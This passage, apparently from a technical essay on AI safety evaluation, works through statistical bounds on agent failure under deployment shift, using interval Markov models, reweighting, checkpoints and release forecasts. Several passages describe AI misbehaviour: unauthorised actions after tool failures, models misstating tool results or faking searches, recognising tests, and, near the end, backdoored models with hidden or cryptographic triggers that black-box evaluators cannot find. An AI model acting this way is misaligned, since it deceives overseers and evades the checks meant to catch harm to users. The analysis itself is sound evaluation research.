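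Hoeffding's inequality loses this advantage because its half-width shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of visits. With 300,000 visits and the same confidence, its upper bound on the chance of failure is 0.22% per step and 89% for a whole run.

Shift widths do not shrink with more data. If deployment might add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of failure at each step, it could raise the chance of failure over 1,000 steps by as much as 9.5 points. An analyst who allows for a shift at every step of a long task therefore has to keep the allowed shift very small, or the bound becomes useless.

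### Three causes of looseness in the example

The choice of interval formula is the largest cause of looseness in the example. Replacing Hoeffding intervals with exact binomial ones lowers the bound from 6.1% to 2.0% with the same data and confidence level.

Rectangularity also loosens the bound, because it puts both rows at their worst at once. With exact intervals, the result is 1.3% if only the row for W is at its worst and 1.4% if only the row for R is. Neither figure is a valid bound, but they show how much of the 2.0% comes from combining the two worst cases. If the chances of moving to U were at the upper ends of their intervals, the chance of seeing so few failures would be 0.42% in each row, and about 1 in 58,000 in both. Rectangularity loosens the bound even more when one cause affects both rows, as with the two timeout settings, where it raised the bound from 0.63% to 1.59%.

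The remaining cause of looseness is that the data are split by transition. The row for R is estimated from only 200 visits, and six intervals have to share the 5% error rate. An analyst who counts whole runs instead needs only one interval. With 14 failures in 1,840 independent runs, the exact upper limit on the failure probability is 1.2% at one-sided 95% confidence.

| Formula | Six transition intervals | One upper limit on whole runs |
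|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| Exact | 2.0% | 1.2% |

(A two-sided interval on whole runs would end at 3.9% or 1.3%. Spending the error rate only on the four upper ends that matter would lower the 2.0% to about 1.9%, so the comparison hardly depends on this choice.)

The transition model cannot estimate the failure rate more precisely than the direct count here, because both give the same estimate, 14/1,840, with the same sampling error. The model's bound is wider because of how the analyst combines the intervals.

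### When to use the transition model

If deployment conditions match the evaluation, the direct interval is better because it gives a lower bound without requiring a choice of states or the Markov property. Schnitzer and colleagues' method can also use direct performance estimates instead of interval MDPs, but they note that such estimates usually apply only to runs with a limited number of steps.

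A direct interval treats each run as a single unit, so it cannot account for a change in only part of the run. If tools fail more often in deployment but the agent recovers from each failure as before, the count of 14 in 1,840 no longer applies. The transition model can keep the row for R and recompute the bound with a new row for W. It can also extend results to longer tasks if each step behaves as it did in the shorter ones. The model has no advantage if every row may have changed by an unknown amount, because the old counts then describe none of them.

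When an analyst does need a transition model, several methods tighten its bounds, but each depends on an assumption that the analyst may not be able to confirm from the evaluation data.

### Sharing data between transitions

When two transitions have the same probability for a known reason, Schnitzer and colleagues pool their counts, a technique called parameter tying. In their drone model, 15 parameters govern 86,912 transitions, so tying can greatly increase the data used to estimate each interval.

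Suppose the analyst of the example agent had divided W into planning and writing, with 1,000 visits and 100 tool failures in each. At the same error rate per interval as before, each state's exact interval for tool failure would extend to 12.8%. If both states use the same tools in the same way, the analyst can pool the counts, which lowers the upper end to 11.9%.

The pooled interval is wrong if the probabilities differ. With true rates of 5% and 15%, the pooled estimate would be close to 10%, and its interval, 8.3% to 11.9%, would contain neither rate. Two rates that match in evaluation may also differ in deployment, for example if only the writing tools change.

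Pooling narrows the intervals but leaves the set rectangular, so the worst case can still use different values for the two transitions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* illustrates stronger links between probabilities, such as one that is always twice another. For a small chain with one shared parameter, an analyst can enforce such a link by solving the ordinary equations at closely spaced values across the parameter's interval and taking the highest result.

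### Listing the possible environments

If deployment will use one of a few known configurations, the analyst can bound each one separately, as with the two timeout settings. The analyst doesn't have to divide the error rate among the configurations, because only the intervals for the one in use need to be correct. The guarantee doesn't hold if the configuration in use is missing from the list.

Certifying a fixed agent this way takes one calculation per environment, but choosing a policy is much harder. Schnitzer and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard even with only two environments, both fully known.

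An analyst without a complete list of possible environments can sample some from the source that will supply the real one and use the worst result as the guarantee. Schnitzer and colleagues also let the analyst ignore the few worst environments, which can raise the guarantee but also raises the stated limit on the risk that the policy will do worse than guaranteed in a new environment. With 300 sampled environments, that limit is 2.7% if none are ignored, 5.2% if five are, and 7.5% if ten are. For the drone, the guarantee with none ignored was a 71.0% chance of reaching the goal safely, and the policy did worse than that in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments from the same source.

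### Bayesian sets fitted to the value function

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that confidence regions protect against more than a bound requires. A region that contains the true probabilities gives a valid bound for every policy and every way of valuing the next states. A bound for one policy requires only that, in each state, the worst-case probabilities give an expected later value no better than the true probabilities do, when both are computed with the values from the robust calculation.

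The method starts with a prior distribution over the transition probabilities, updates it with the counts, and draws samples from the updated distribution. For a given set of state values, it computes the expected next value under each sample and finds a level worse than nearly all of these expected values. It then builds the smallest uncertainty set whose worst case equals that level. Solving the robust equation with this set gives new state values, which may need a different set. The method adds the new values to its list, enlarges the set to cover them, and repeats until the result is safe. It may never finish, in which case the analyst can use ordinary Bayesian regions for the states that still cause problems.

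In the example, the values are the failure probabilities x and y. The analyst can divide the 5% error rate between two rows instead of among six transitions. With a prior that treats all distributions in a row as equally likely, the bound is about 1.6%, compared with 2.0% for exact intervals.

Petrik and Russell first tested the method on one state with five possible next states, aiming for 95% confidence. Bounds from Hoeffding regions and ordinary Bayesian regions were never wrong, so they were too cautious. Bounds from the fitted sets were wrong about 5% of the time, as intended. In two larger problems, a standard test called RiverSwim and a model of a growing animal population, the fitted sets gave tighter bounds than the other regions but were still never wrong. Petrik and Russell expect sets of other shapes, including non-rectangular ones, to make the bounds less cautious.

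For a small chain with a fixed policy, the analyst can avoid rectangularity by drawing complete models from the updated distribution, computing the failure probability of each, and reporting the value that 95% of them fall below. With the same prior, this value is just over 1.2% in the example, close to the direct interval. Unlike the direct interval, this method still works after the analyst replaces one row. Its guarantee is Bayesian, so a reader who rejects the prior has no reason to accept the bound.

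Choosing a policy by this percentile rule is harder. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) treat the unknown probabilities as random and ask which ways of scoring a policy allow a state-by-state calculation like the Bellman equation. Under mild conditions, among scores that depend only on the distribution of a policy's possible returns, only the worst case, the best case and the average can qualify. Optimising a percentile is NP-hard, and so is optimising the average when the unknown probabilities stay fixed throughout a run.

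### Coarser steps

An analyst can also reduce the number of intervals by merging steps. Meggendorfer and colleagues replace a group of states, which they call a fragment, with a single step that records only where the process leaves the group. The analyst then estimates only the probability of each exit.

In the example, we can treat each tool failure and the recovery attempt after it as part of a single step from W. With these steps merged, 14 of the 2,000 visits to W end in U, 160 return to W and 1,826 end in D. Three exact intervals with 95% joint confidence give a bound of 1.4%. Merging the returns as well turns the whole run into one step, which is equivalent to the direct count and gives the same limit of 1.2%.

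In tests by Meggendorfer and colleagues, merging simple chains of states reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 1.23 on average and 2.01 at best. Merging and their other improvements, including better interval formulas, together cut the samples needed for a bound on a specific outcome by factors of 2 to 134 across nine problems.

The probabilities of a merged step remain valid only while everything inside it stays the same. After merging R into W, the analyst can no longer work out what happens if tools fail twice as often. It therefore makes sense to merge only the parts of a task that will stay the same in deployment.

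### Checkpoints

A checkpoint interrupts a long task and returns the agent to a known state, for example by starting a new session from a verified copy of the files. Errors in the model then build up over fewer steps. With e = 0.001 and a checkpoint every 50 steps, the probability of being in any given set of states differs between the models by at most 4.9 percentage points just before a checkpoint. Without checkpoints, the bound after 1,000 steps is 63 percentage points.

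Lobel and Parr also give a bound for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. If the agent can earn up to 1 per step over H steps, the total differs between the models by at most

H − ( 1 − (1 − e)^H ) / e

With e = 0.001, the bound for 1,000 uninterrupted steps is 368. If the steps are split into 20 segments of 50, each starting from a known state that is the same in both models, the total bound is 24.

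Checkpoints do not improve the bound for harm they cannot undo. For example, restoring the agent's files does not recall an email it has already sent. If the error of 0.001 represents an extra chance of an irreversible unauthorised action at each step, the bound is 4.9% per segment but still 63% over all 20 segments.

Checkpoints can still prevent some irreversible failures if the danger builds up during a run. In the earlier example, the agent took an unauthorised action after 3.3% of first tool failures but after 25% of later ones. If the developer starts a new session after every successful recovery, and the agent then treats the next tool failure like a first one, the overall failure probability falls from 0.76% to 0.57%. If tools fail twice as often, the probability is 1.0% with checkpoints and 1.84% without them, so checkpoints also make the agent less sensitive to an increase in tool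 failures.

This calculation assumes that the new session removes everything that made later failures more dangerous. But notes from the earlier session, altered permissions or a broken tool could all persist into the new one and keep the danger high, so the developer has to test the agent again with the checkpoints in place.

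## Shift widths that can be estimated

Better formulas, pooled counts and checkpoints do not determine how far the probabilities in deployment may lie from those in the evaluation. In six situations, data or an engineering limit can at least partly determine this shift width. Each estimate assumes that something stays the same between evaluation and deployment, and is only as credible as the case for that assumption.

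### One mechanism changes and its new rate is known

In the example, tools failed on 10% of visits to W. Suppose the logs of the system where the agent will work show that the same tools fail 30% of the time there. The developer can learn this without running the agent, because the logs record failed calls from any program. (Logs usually count failures per call, so the analyst may have to convert them into failures per visit to W.) With t for the chance of a tool failure, the two equations for the example combine into

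x = (0.002 + 0.05t) / (1 − 0.8t)

This gives 0.76% at t = 0.1 and 2.2% at t = 0.3. With exact intervals for the other probabilities, the worst-case bound rises from 2.0% to 5.0%.

The calculation assumes that the agent responds to tool failures as it did in the evaluation. That can be false even if the agent has not changed. If the model has separate states for first and later tool failures, with the counts given earlier, t = 0.3 leads to a failure probability of 3.6% instead of 2.2%, because more runs reach a second failure. The kind of failure may also differ. Tools that timed out in the evaluation might deny access in deployment, which gives the agent a reason to look for another way in. An evaluator can check this by deliberately causing the kind of failure seen in deployment and counting what the agent does next.

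### The mix of tasks changes and the new mix is known

Suppose the 1,840 evaluation runs consisted of 1,656 coding tasks with 6 failures and 184 correspondence tasks with 8 failures. The failure rates are 0.36% and 4.3%. If half the tasks in deployment are correspondence, the analyst reweights the two rates and gets 2.4%, about three times the overall rate in the test. The sampling error also grows, because half the weight now falls on a rate estimated from only 184 runs. With exact upper limits on the two rates that hold jointly at 95% confidence, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 1.5% for the original mix and 4.6% for the new one.

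The safest approach is to reweight whole runs or to fit a separate chain to each task type. Reweighting one state's row in a shared chain requires each task type's share of the visits to that state, which can differ a good deal from its share of the runs.

Reweighting requires the failure rate of each type of task. Without those rates, the analyst could use the total variation distance between the two mixes, but that distance is 0.4 here, which only shows that the failure rate cannot rise by more than 40 percentage points. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of distance to agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. Its validation rule accepts a modification only if the estimated gain on tasks the agent used to fail exceeds the possible loss on tasks it used to complete, after an allowance for estimation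 error. The guaranteed gains add up over successive modifications. One theorem covers changes in users' tasks over that period by deducting the accumulated total variation distance from the total gain, and another covers a mismatch between evaluation and deployment. With rewards between 0 and 1, a drift of 0.05 would outweigh a guaranteed gain of three percentage points. The evaluator also needs fresh reference data after every accepted modification, because the agent has changed.

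A sharper result holds when every test has succeeded. It comes from work on nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when a measurement leaves its safe range. Engineers tested the software of one such system, at the Sizewell B power station in England, on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The standard calculation requires each kind of demand to make up the same proportion of the tests as of real demands. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what the tests support when the proportions differ.

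Suppose class i of demands has passed n_i tests and will make up a share p_i of real use. If its unknown failure probability is q_i, the chance that every test in every class succeeds is at most exp(−Σ n_i q_i). At 95% confidence, the analyst keeps every combination of q_i for which this is at least 5%, so Σ n_i q_i can be no more than ln 20, or about 3. The worst case is like nature's sorting procedure. It puts all the allowed failure probability into the class with the most real use per test, which gives

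bound = 3 × the largest p_i / n_i

In a numerical example, 3,000 tests cover five classes, and one rare class has only 6 of them. If real use matches the test, the bound is 0.1%. If the rare class's share of use rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the formula gives a bound of 5.1%, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%. The 3,000 tests are then in effect equivalent to 59, because a sample with the new proportions and 6 tests in the rare class would contain 59 tests in all. An older formula, by Ehrenberger, gives 0.2%, which is misleadingly low.

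A developer who anticipates the shift can prepare for it with relatively few extra tests. Adding 300 tests of the rare class lowers the bound for the new mix to 0.22%. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes preserves the original bound for any change in which no class gains more than 10 percentage points. The developer therefore needs only a limit on how much each class's share can grow, not the exact new mix. Without such a limit, a bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 successful tests in every class.

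*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) describes an earlier method, which tracks changes in how often each segment of a program's code runs. In some cases it gives a maximum failure rate that holds for any change in use. But it starts from an estimate of the faults remaining in the program, which has no obvious counterpart in a language model.

### Whether the visible change reveals the hidden one

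Reweighting assumes that each type of task is as risky in deployment as it was in the test. Writing letters for a law firm and writing them for a school may both count as "correspondence" but differ in ways the analyst has not recorded.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested a similar assumption on 680 studies at 65 sites, from two large projects in which laboratories repeated the same social science experiments. For each pair of sites, they predicted the result at one from the result at the other, adjusting for recorded characteristics such as age, gender, education and political views. The prediction intervals missed the actual results too often. They also cite separate research on welfare-to-work programmes, in which changes in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

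Their second, more encouraging finding is that the hidden shift was often smaller than the visible one when both were measured on a suitable standardised scale. An analyst could therefore measure the visible shift and use it as a limit on the hidden one. Intervals built this way were reliable and much shorter than intervals that allowed for the worst possible hidden shift.

This is about the closest the literature comes to measuring the width of a shift whose causes nobody has identified. Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the two populations are separated by many small, random influences, none of which pushes in a particular direction. They warn against using it when recruitment changes, for example from university students to middle-aged participants. The model might fit an agent that moves between two similar offices, but probably not one that moves from test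 users to the public, some of whom will try to make it misbehave. The study did not include AI agents, so a developer would have to check the pattern on several deployments before relying on it.

### Deployment comes from the same source as the sampled environments

An agent may serve many customers, each with different tools and habits. If the developer has tested it in a random sample of these customers' environments, they can use the variation between environments to estimate how much the next one is likely to differ. Schnitzer and colleagues base their guarantee on this idea, using the worst bound found in any sampled environment.

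Suppose the agent's failure rate in each sampled environment is known exactly. A random sample of N environments contains none of the riskiest 5% with probability 0.95^N. If it contains at least one, the highest failure rate in the sample is at least as high as the rate in every environment outside the riskiest 5%. With 59 environments, the chance of missing the riskiest 5% entirely is just under 5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of new environments will have a failure rate above the highest one observed.

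For 300 environments and 99% confidence, the same formula gives a risk of 1.5%. Schnitzer and colleagues state 2.7% because they have only estimated bounds for each environment, and some of these may be wrong. They set each bound's chance of error at 0.01%, so the chance of at least one error among 300 bounds is about 3%, more than the 1% that the overall guarantee allows. Their proof therefore accounts for a few wrong bounds, which makes the stated risk somewhat higher. In their tests, the actual risk was between 0.2% and 0.5%.

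All of this depends on drawing the sampled environments and the new one independently from the same source. Customers who volunteer for a pilot may have better-maintained systems than those who sign up later. The guarantee is also an average over future customers, so it is of little use to a customer who knows their system is unusual.

### A small sample from deployment exists

A developer can release the agent to a few users first and count what happens. The simplest model for the count treats each run as an independent trial with the same chance of a mishap. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) uses this model for autonomous vehicles. A limited release is usually too small to bound a rare failure directly, but it can measure the common transitions well. Suppose it includes 300 visits to W, with 60 tool failures. The 95% interval for the tool-failure rate runs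 from about 16% to 25%. If the rate is 25% and the other probabilities are as measured in the evaluation, the example agent fails in 1.8% of runs. Only about three unauthorised actions would follow those 60 tool failures, too few to tell a 5% risk from an 8% one. The row for R therefore still has to come from the evaluation, on the assumption that it has not changed.

Estimates from a limited release apply to later use only if the later users are similar and the safeguards stay in place. If a person approves every risky action during the limited release and nobody does so afterwards, the estimates describe a different process from the one in later use.

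Roboticists have a more systematic version of this idea, because they often design a controller in simulation and then run it on a real machine. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured the gap between a simple model of a moving vehicle and two real systems, a set of small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot. They repeatedly sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared where it ended up with the position the model predicted. They took the largest discrepancy as the width.

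The calculation is the same as for sampled environments. With 600 observations of the wheeled robots, there is 95% confidence that the largest observed discrepancy exceeds at least 99.5% of all discrepancies. For the four-legged robot, with 100 observations, the figure is 97%. A further 1,800 observations of the wheeled robots agreed with the 99.5% figure. The researchers then added random errors of up to the largest observed size to the simulation and adjusted the controllers until they worked despite the errors. In further tests on the real machines, the wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 and the four-legged robot in all 10.

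Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, so the hardware tests are weaker evidence than they look. The width also applies only to a single step, and if 0.5% of steps exceed it independently, a run of 200 steps has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The simulated errors were random within the permitted size, whereas worst-case analysis of an interval MDP assumes the most harmful one at every step. The equivalent test for an AI agent would be to replay a random sample of real deployment states through the test environment and compare the distributions over next states with those in deployment. That takes many repetitions per state, since one observed transition cannot show how far a probability is off.

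A sample from deployment can also be used to adjust the agent instead of the interval. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, let a language model withhold answers to mathematics problems when its uncertainty score is too high. They set the cutoff using n labelled problems from the new domain. If α is the tolerated rate of wrong submissions, the cutoff may let through at most (n + 1)α − 1 wrong answers on those problems, rounded down. The expected rate on new problems is then at most α, provided they come from the same source. For a model with 8 billion parameters on a harder set of problems, this cut wrong submissions from 30.3% to 5.8%, against a target of 6.5%, but the model submitted answers to only about 22% of the problems. With a 5% target and fewer than 19 labelled problems, the model submits no answers.

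### A hard limit bounds a probability

Engineering can sometimes limit a probability that nobody has measured. An agent whose credentials do not allow it to delete records will not delete any, whatever its users ask, unless it obtains other credentials or the access control fails. The analyst can replace the deletion transition in the chain with one for access control failure, which analysts usually have more experience estimating.

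Limits on repetition can be just as useful. In the example, the rate of tool failures in deployment might be completely unknown. If tools failed on nearly every visit to W and the other probabilities stayed as measured, the agent would go back and forth between W and R, and about 26% of runs would end in an unauthorised action. Suppose the developer changes the surrounding software so that a second tool failure in the same run hands the task to a person. Then the agent enters R at most once. Even if tools almost always fail, its chance of an unauthorised action is

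0.002 + 0.998 × (0.05 + 0.8 × 0.002) = 5.3%

This holds for every possible tool-failure rate, so the analyst can use an interval from 0% to 99.8% and still get a usable bound.

A cap on admissions similarly bounds how far the mix of tasks can shift. If the service limits correspondence to 30% of its runs, the two failure rates in the earlier illustration give an overall failure rate of at most 1.6%, whatever users request.

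Such limits depend on the software working as intended, even when the agent tries to get around it. They also do not change the remaining probabilities. The 5.3% relies on the measured 5% chance of an unauthorised action after a tool failure, and the cap on repetition does not confirm that figure.

### Past forecasts and outcomes exist

A developer who has forecast the behavior of earlier releases can check how wrong the forecasts were. Until recently, there was hardly any public record of such checks for language models. The most detailed is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared forecasts with outcomes for three releases in the GPT-5 series.

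The researchers take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, with fixed instructions for each category, then labels the replies. The share of replies in a category is the forecast for that category. After release, the researchers apply the same labelling to real traffic. They tracked 20 categories, about half of them disallowed content such as harassment. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task.

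The data come from about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. They exclude business customers, programmers who use the models through OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made the forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they revised the forecasts to make the simulation more realistic.

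Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the outcome. Part of that correlation arises because some categories are always far more common than others. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content the figure was 92%, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that have caused trouble before.

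A forecast that nothing will change is harder to beat. Before seeing the outcomes, the researchers predicted that the simulation would beat it for GPT-5.4. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the data did not support the prediction. Some of the GPT-5.4 results, given as rates per 100,000 replies, show why.

| Category | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Error of forecast | Error if nothing had changed |
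|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what tools returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behavior would fall sharply, but it tripled.

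### Where the forecasts went wrong

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error. They isolated the effect of the simulated environment by having GPT-5.4 continue real GPT-5.4 conversations and comparing the result with actual traffic. They isolated the effect of outdated conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's replies to old and new conversations in the same simulated environment. The environment caused the largest errors, including most of the 21-fold miss. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between their software for generating replies and the production software.

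This division is perhaps the study's most useful result for someone setting interval widths. The change in what users asked for, the shift people tend to worry about, had a modest effect over a few months, while an unintended discrepancy in the test set-up had a much larger one.

The simulation largely avoids one such discrepancy, which is that a model may recognise a conventional evaluation as a test. If it then behaves differently, the results can be useless as a forecast. A separate copy of GPT-5.2, asked whether each conversation was a test, classified 98.9% to 100% of conventional evaluations and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. For simulated deployment, this and two other measures of test recognition were all within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic.

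Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change things outside the conversation. For internal coding work, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 recorded sessions. A second model could not tell simulated sessions from real ones when the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without those aids. The researchers also wanted to reproduce temporary faults, because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. This is a good reason to be wary of assuming that an agent behaves the same after every kind of tool failure.

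Outside researchers rarely have recent traffic. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent traffic.

The paper lists several limits. The labels are only as good as the model that assigns them, and detecting deception often depends on a readable record of the model's reasoning. The conversations have to resemble those the new model will have, so the results are of little use for a release that gives users new kinds of tools. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Rates of misbehavior also varied during the life of a single model, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, although changes to the system's instructions complicate that comparison. The rates measured in a week-long limited release may therefore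 not hold in later weeks.

### How much coverage three releases can support

Suppose an analyst wants a factor by which the true rate might exceed the forecast at the next release. For each past release, take the worst error in any category. Assume that the releases are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they came says nothing about the size of their errors. Then, among n past errors and the next one, each is equally likely to be the largest. The next error is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1), so a width equal to the largest past error covers it with probability

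n / (n + 1)

Three releases support 75% coverage, and 95% coverage requires nineteen. Chen and Li's rule needs 19 labelled problems for a 5% target for the same reason. The three GPT-5 forecasts span about seven months, and at that pace the other sixteen would take about three years. With nineteen releases, coverage is 95% only on average over possible histories. Having 95% confidence that the width covers at least 95% of future releases requires 59, the same number as for sampled environments.

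The right unit to count is the release, because the 20 categories in a release share the same model, conversations and simulation software, so one fault can spoil many of them together. The 60 pairs therefore don't justify a figure of 60/61, or 98%.

Nine categories of disallowed content have published figures for all three releases. In these categories, the worst forecasts underestimated the true rate by factors of 2.0, 4.0 and 3.5. If the releases are exchangeable, a factor of 4 would cover the next release's worst error in these categories with 75% probability. For all 20 categories, the factor has to be at least 21.

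A width can also be estimated from the past errors of assuming that nothing changes, which needs no simulation. Neither method clearly gives the narrower width. In the same nine categories, the no-change assumption's worst errors were 18-fold, 2.5-fold and 5.6-fold, though the 18-fold error came from a category with only a handful of cases. Over all 20 categories at the GPT-5.4 release, its worst error was 5.6-fold, compared with 21-fold for the simulation.

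Applying the factor of 4 to the example agent would raise its failure probability from 0.76% to 3.0%, and the factor of 21 would raise it to 16%. In the transition model, the factor of 4 quadruples the probabilities of both moves into U, which means a shift width of 0.6 percentage points at W and 15 points at R. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, because the study measured single chat replies and the example concerns whole runs with tools.

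Exchangeability is doubtful even for OpenAI's next release. The record may be too pessimistic, because the researchers have repaired what they believe caused the largest errors, or too optimistic, because a new model may come with new tools. Three data points are too few to tell which effect is stronger. Still, a developer who publishes forecasts and outcomes for every release builds a record that outsiders can check and that testing before release cannot provide.

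### Failures too rare to appear in the evaluation

A deployment may involve billions of inputs when the evaluation had a million. Even if both come from the same source, the worst inputs in deployment will be worse than any in the test. Jones and colleagues proposed one way to forecast them in 2025, which starts by scoring every test input on how close the model came to failing. Suppose one input in 10 scores above 2, one in 100 above 3 and one in 1,000 above 4. If this trend continues, one in a million would score above 7.

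In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested such forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic. The score reflected the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. An interval centred on the forecast would have had half its width below it, where none of the true values lay.

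The line can be misleading if the model's highest scores curve away from a straight line, or if deployment contains a rare kind of input that is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if the scores on common inputs carry little information about the rare ones, no forecasting method can help. They propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the inputs into a small set that represents the evaluation and a large one that represents deployment, forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. Because a model could become more predictable by getting worse, they allow only changes that would lower an input's risk score.

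This reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs about 60-fold in a game where a language model must not reveal a password, and 14-fold in a simulated maze with rare traps. Worst-case risk also fell in both, by about as much as with direct training for low risk, or more. The gains on the toxic prompts were smaller. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the typical reduction was about threefold under a version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible.

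Better forecasts of this kind would narrow the part of a shift width that comes from the larger scale of deployment. Because the training produces a new policy, the developer has to apply the training before the final evaluation. The large training set also has to include the rare kind of input. If neither set includes it, the model can pass every check on its forecasts and still fail on that input in deployment.

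## Shift widths that evaluation data cannot supply

No analysis of the evaluation data can reveal a failure that depends on a situation the evaluation never produced. A short argument with two imaginary agents proves this and shows how wrong a bound can be as a result.

### Two agents with the same test record

Agent A never takes an unauthorised action. Agent B behaves exactly like A, except that it always takes an unauthorised action in one situation, such as when a customer's system gives it administrator rights by mistake.

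Suppose the situation comes up in 0.001% of evaluation runs. The chance that 10,000 runs all miss it is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. When they miss it, nothing in the records distinguishes A from B, so any method of estimating risk from those records gives the same result for both agents.

If the situation makes up 1% of deployment runs, A's failure probability in deployment is 0 and B's is 1%. An estimate of 0 is one percentage point too low for B, and an estimate of 1% is one point too high for A. Any method's average errors for the two agents add up to at least 0.9 points, so its average error for at least one of them is 0.45 points or more.

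Reporting an upper limit instead of an estimate doesn't help. Suppose a method guarantees a limit at or above the true deployment risk in 95% of evaluations. For B, the limit must then be 1% or more in 95% of evaluations. Only 9.5% of B's evaluations include the dangerous situation, so at least 85.5% must lack it and still give a limit of 1% or more. A produces those same records equally often, so harmless A also gets a limit of 1% or more at least 85.5% of the time. If the situation could make up 30% of deployment, the same reasoning raises the limit to 30%. The limit therefore depends on how common someone thinks the situation could become, and evaluation runs contain no information about that.

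After 10,000 runs without a failure, the 3/N rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. That limit holds in the test, where B fails 0.001% of the time, but B's failure rate in deployment is about 1%, 33 times the limit. An evaluator would need about 300,000 test runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the situation at least once, compared with about 300 runs in deployment. An evaluator who suspected this particular situation could create it and see B fail in a single run. The argument therefore applies to situations that nobody thought to create or could create in a test.

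Agents like B can arise without sabotage. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that training data determine a model's behavior only on a narrow range of inputs. Infinitely many functions fit the same data but differ on other inputs. Which one a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies to learn some functions rather than others that come from choices such as the network's architecture and the training algorithm.

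Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a case from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end of training the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. An agent that headed for the coin and one that headed for the wall would have had the same record on every training level.

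### What a black-box evaluator can and cannot learn

A black-box evaluator sees only an agent's inputs and outputs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns the two-agent argument into a theorem about such evaluators. The model has a hidden internal switch that certain inputs, called triggers, turn on. Triggers make up at most a share ε of evaluation inputs and at least a share δ of deployment inputs. On all other inputs, the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one. If L is the extra harm per trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, then any estimate from m randomly drawn evaluation inputs has an average error of at least

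(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for one of the two models. With the figures above and L = 1, this is 0.23 percentage points. The direct argument gave twice as much because Srivastava's proof first reduces the estimate to a yes-or-no decision, which loses a factor of two.

Deployment can differ from evaluation without any deception. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that developers tested on a dataset with very little snow and sold to someone who lives in a snowy region.

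Another theorem covers evaluators who choose each input in light of the model's earlier answers, as people do when they try to provoke a failure. Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so no choice of input is better than any other. The guaranteed error is then only (εL/4)(1 − mε), about a thousandth of the previous figure in our example, because triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in deployment as in the test. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that evaluators who search persistently in this way will miss a situation that is common in deployment.

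Srivastava uses cryptography to get a large error despite a determined search. A trapdoor function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input contains a puzzle and a proposed solution, and the model misbehaves only if the solution is correct. Someone with the key can make every deployment input a trigger, while an evaluator without it has almost no chance of finding one. The evaluator must also be unable to compute the function, because otherwise they could pick a solution and compute the matching puzzle. This setup resembles sabotage by someone with a secret more than an ordinary change of users.

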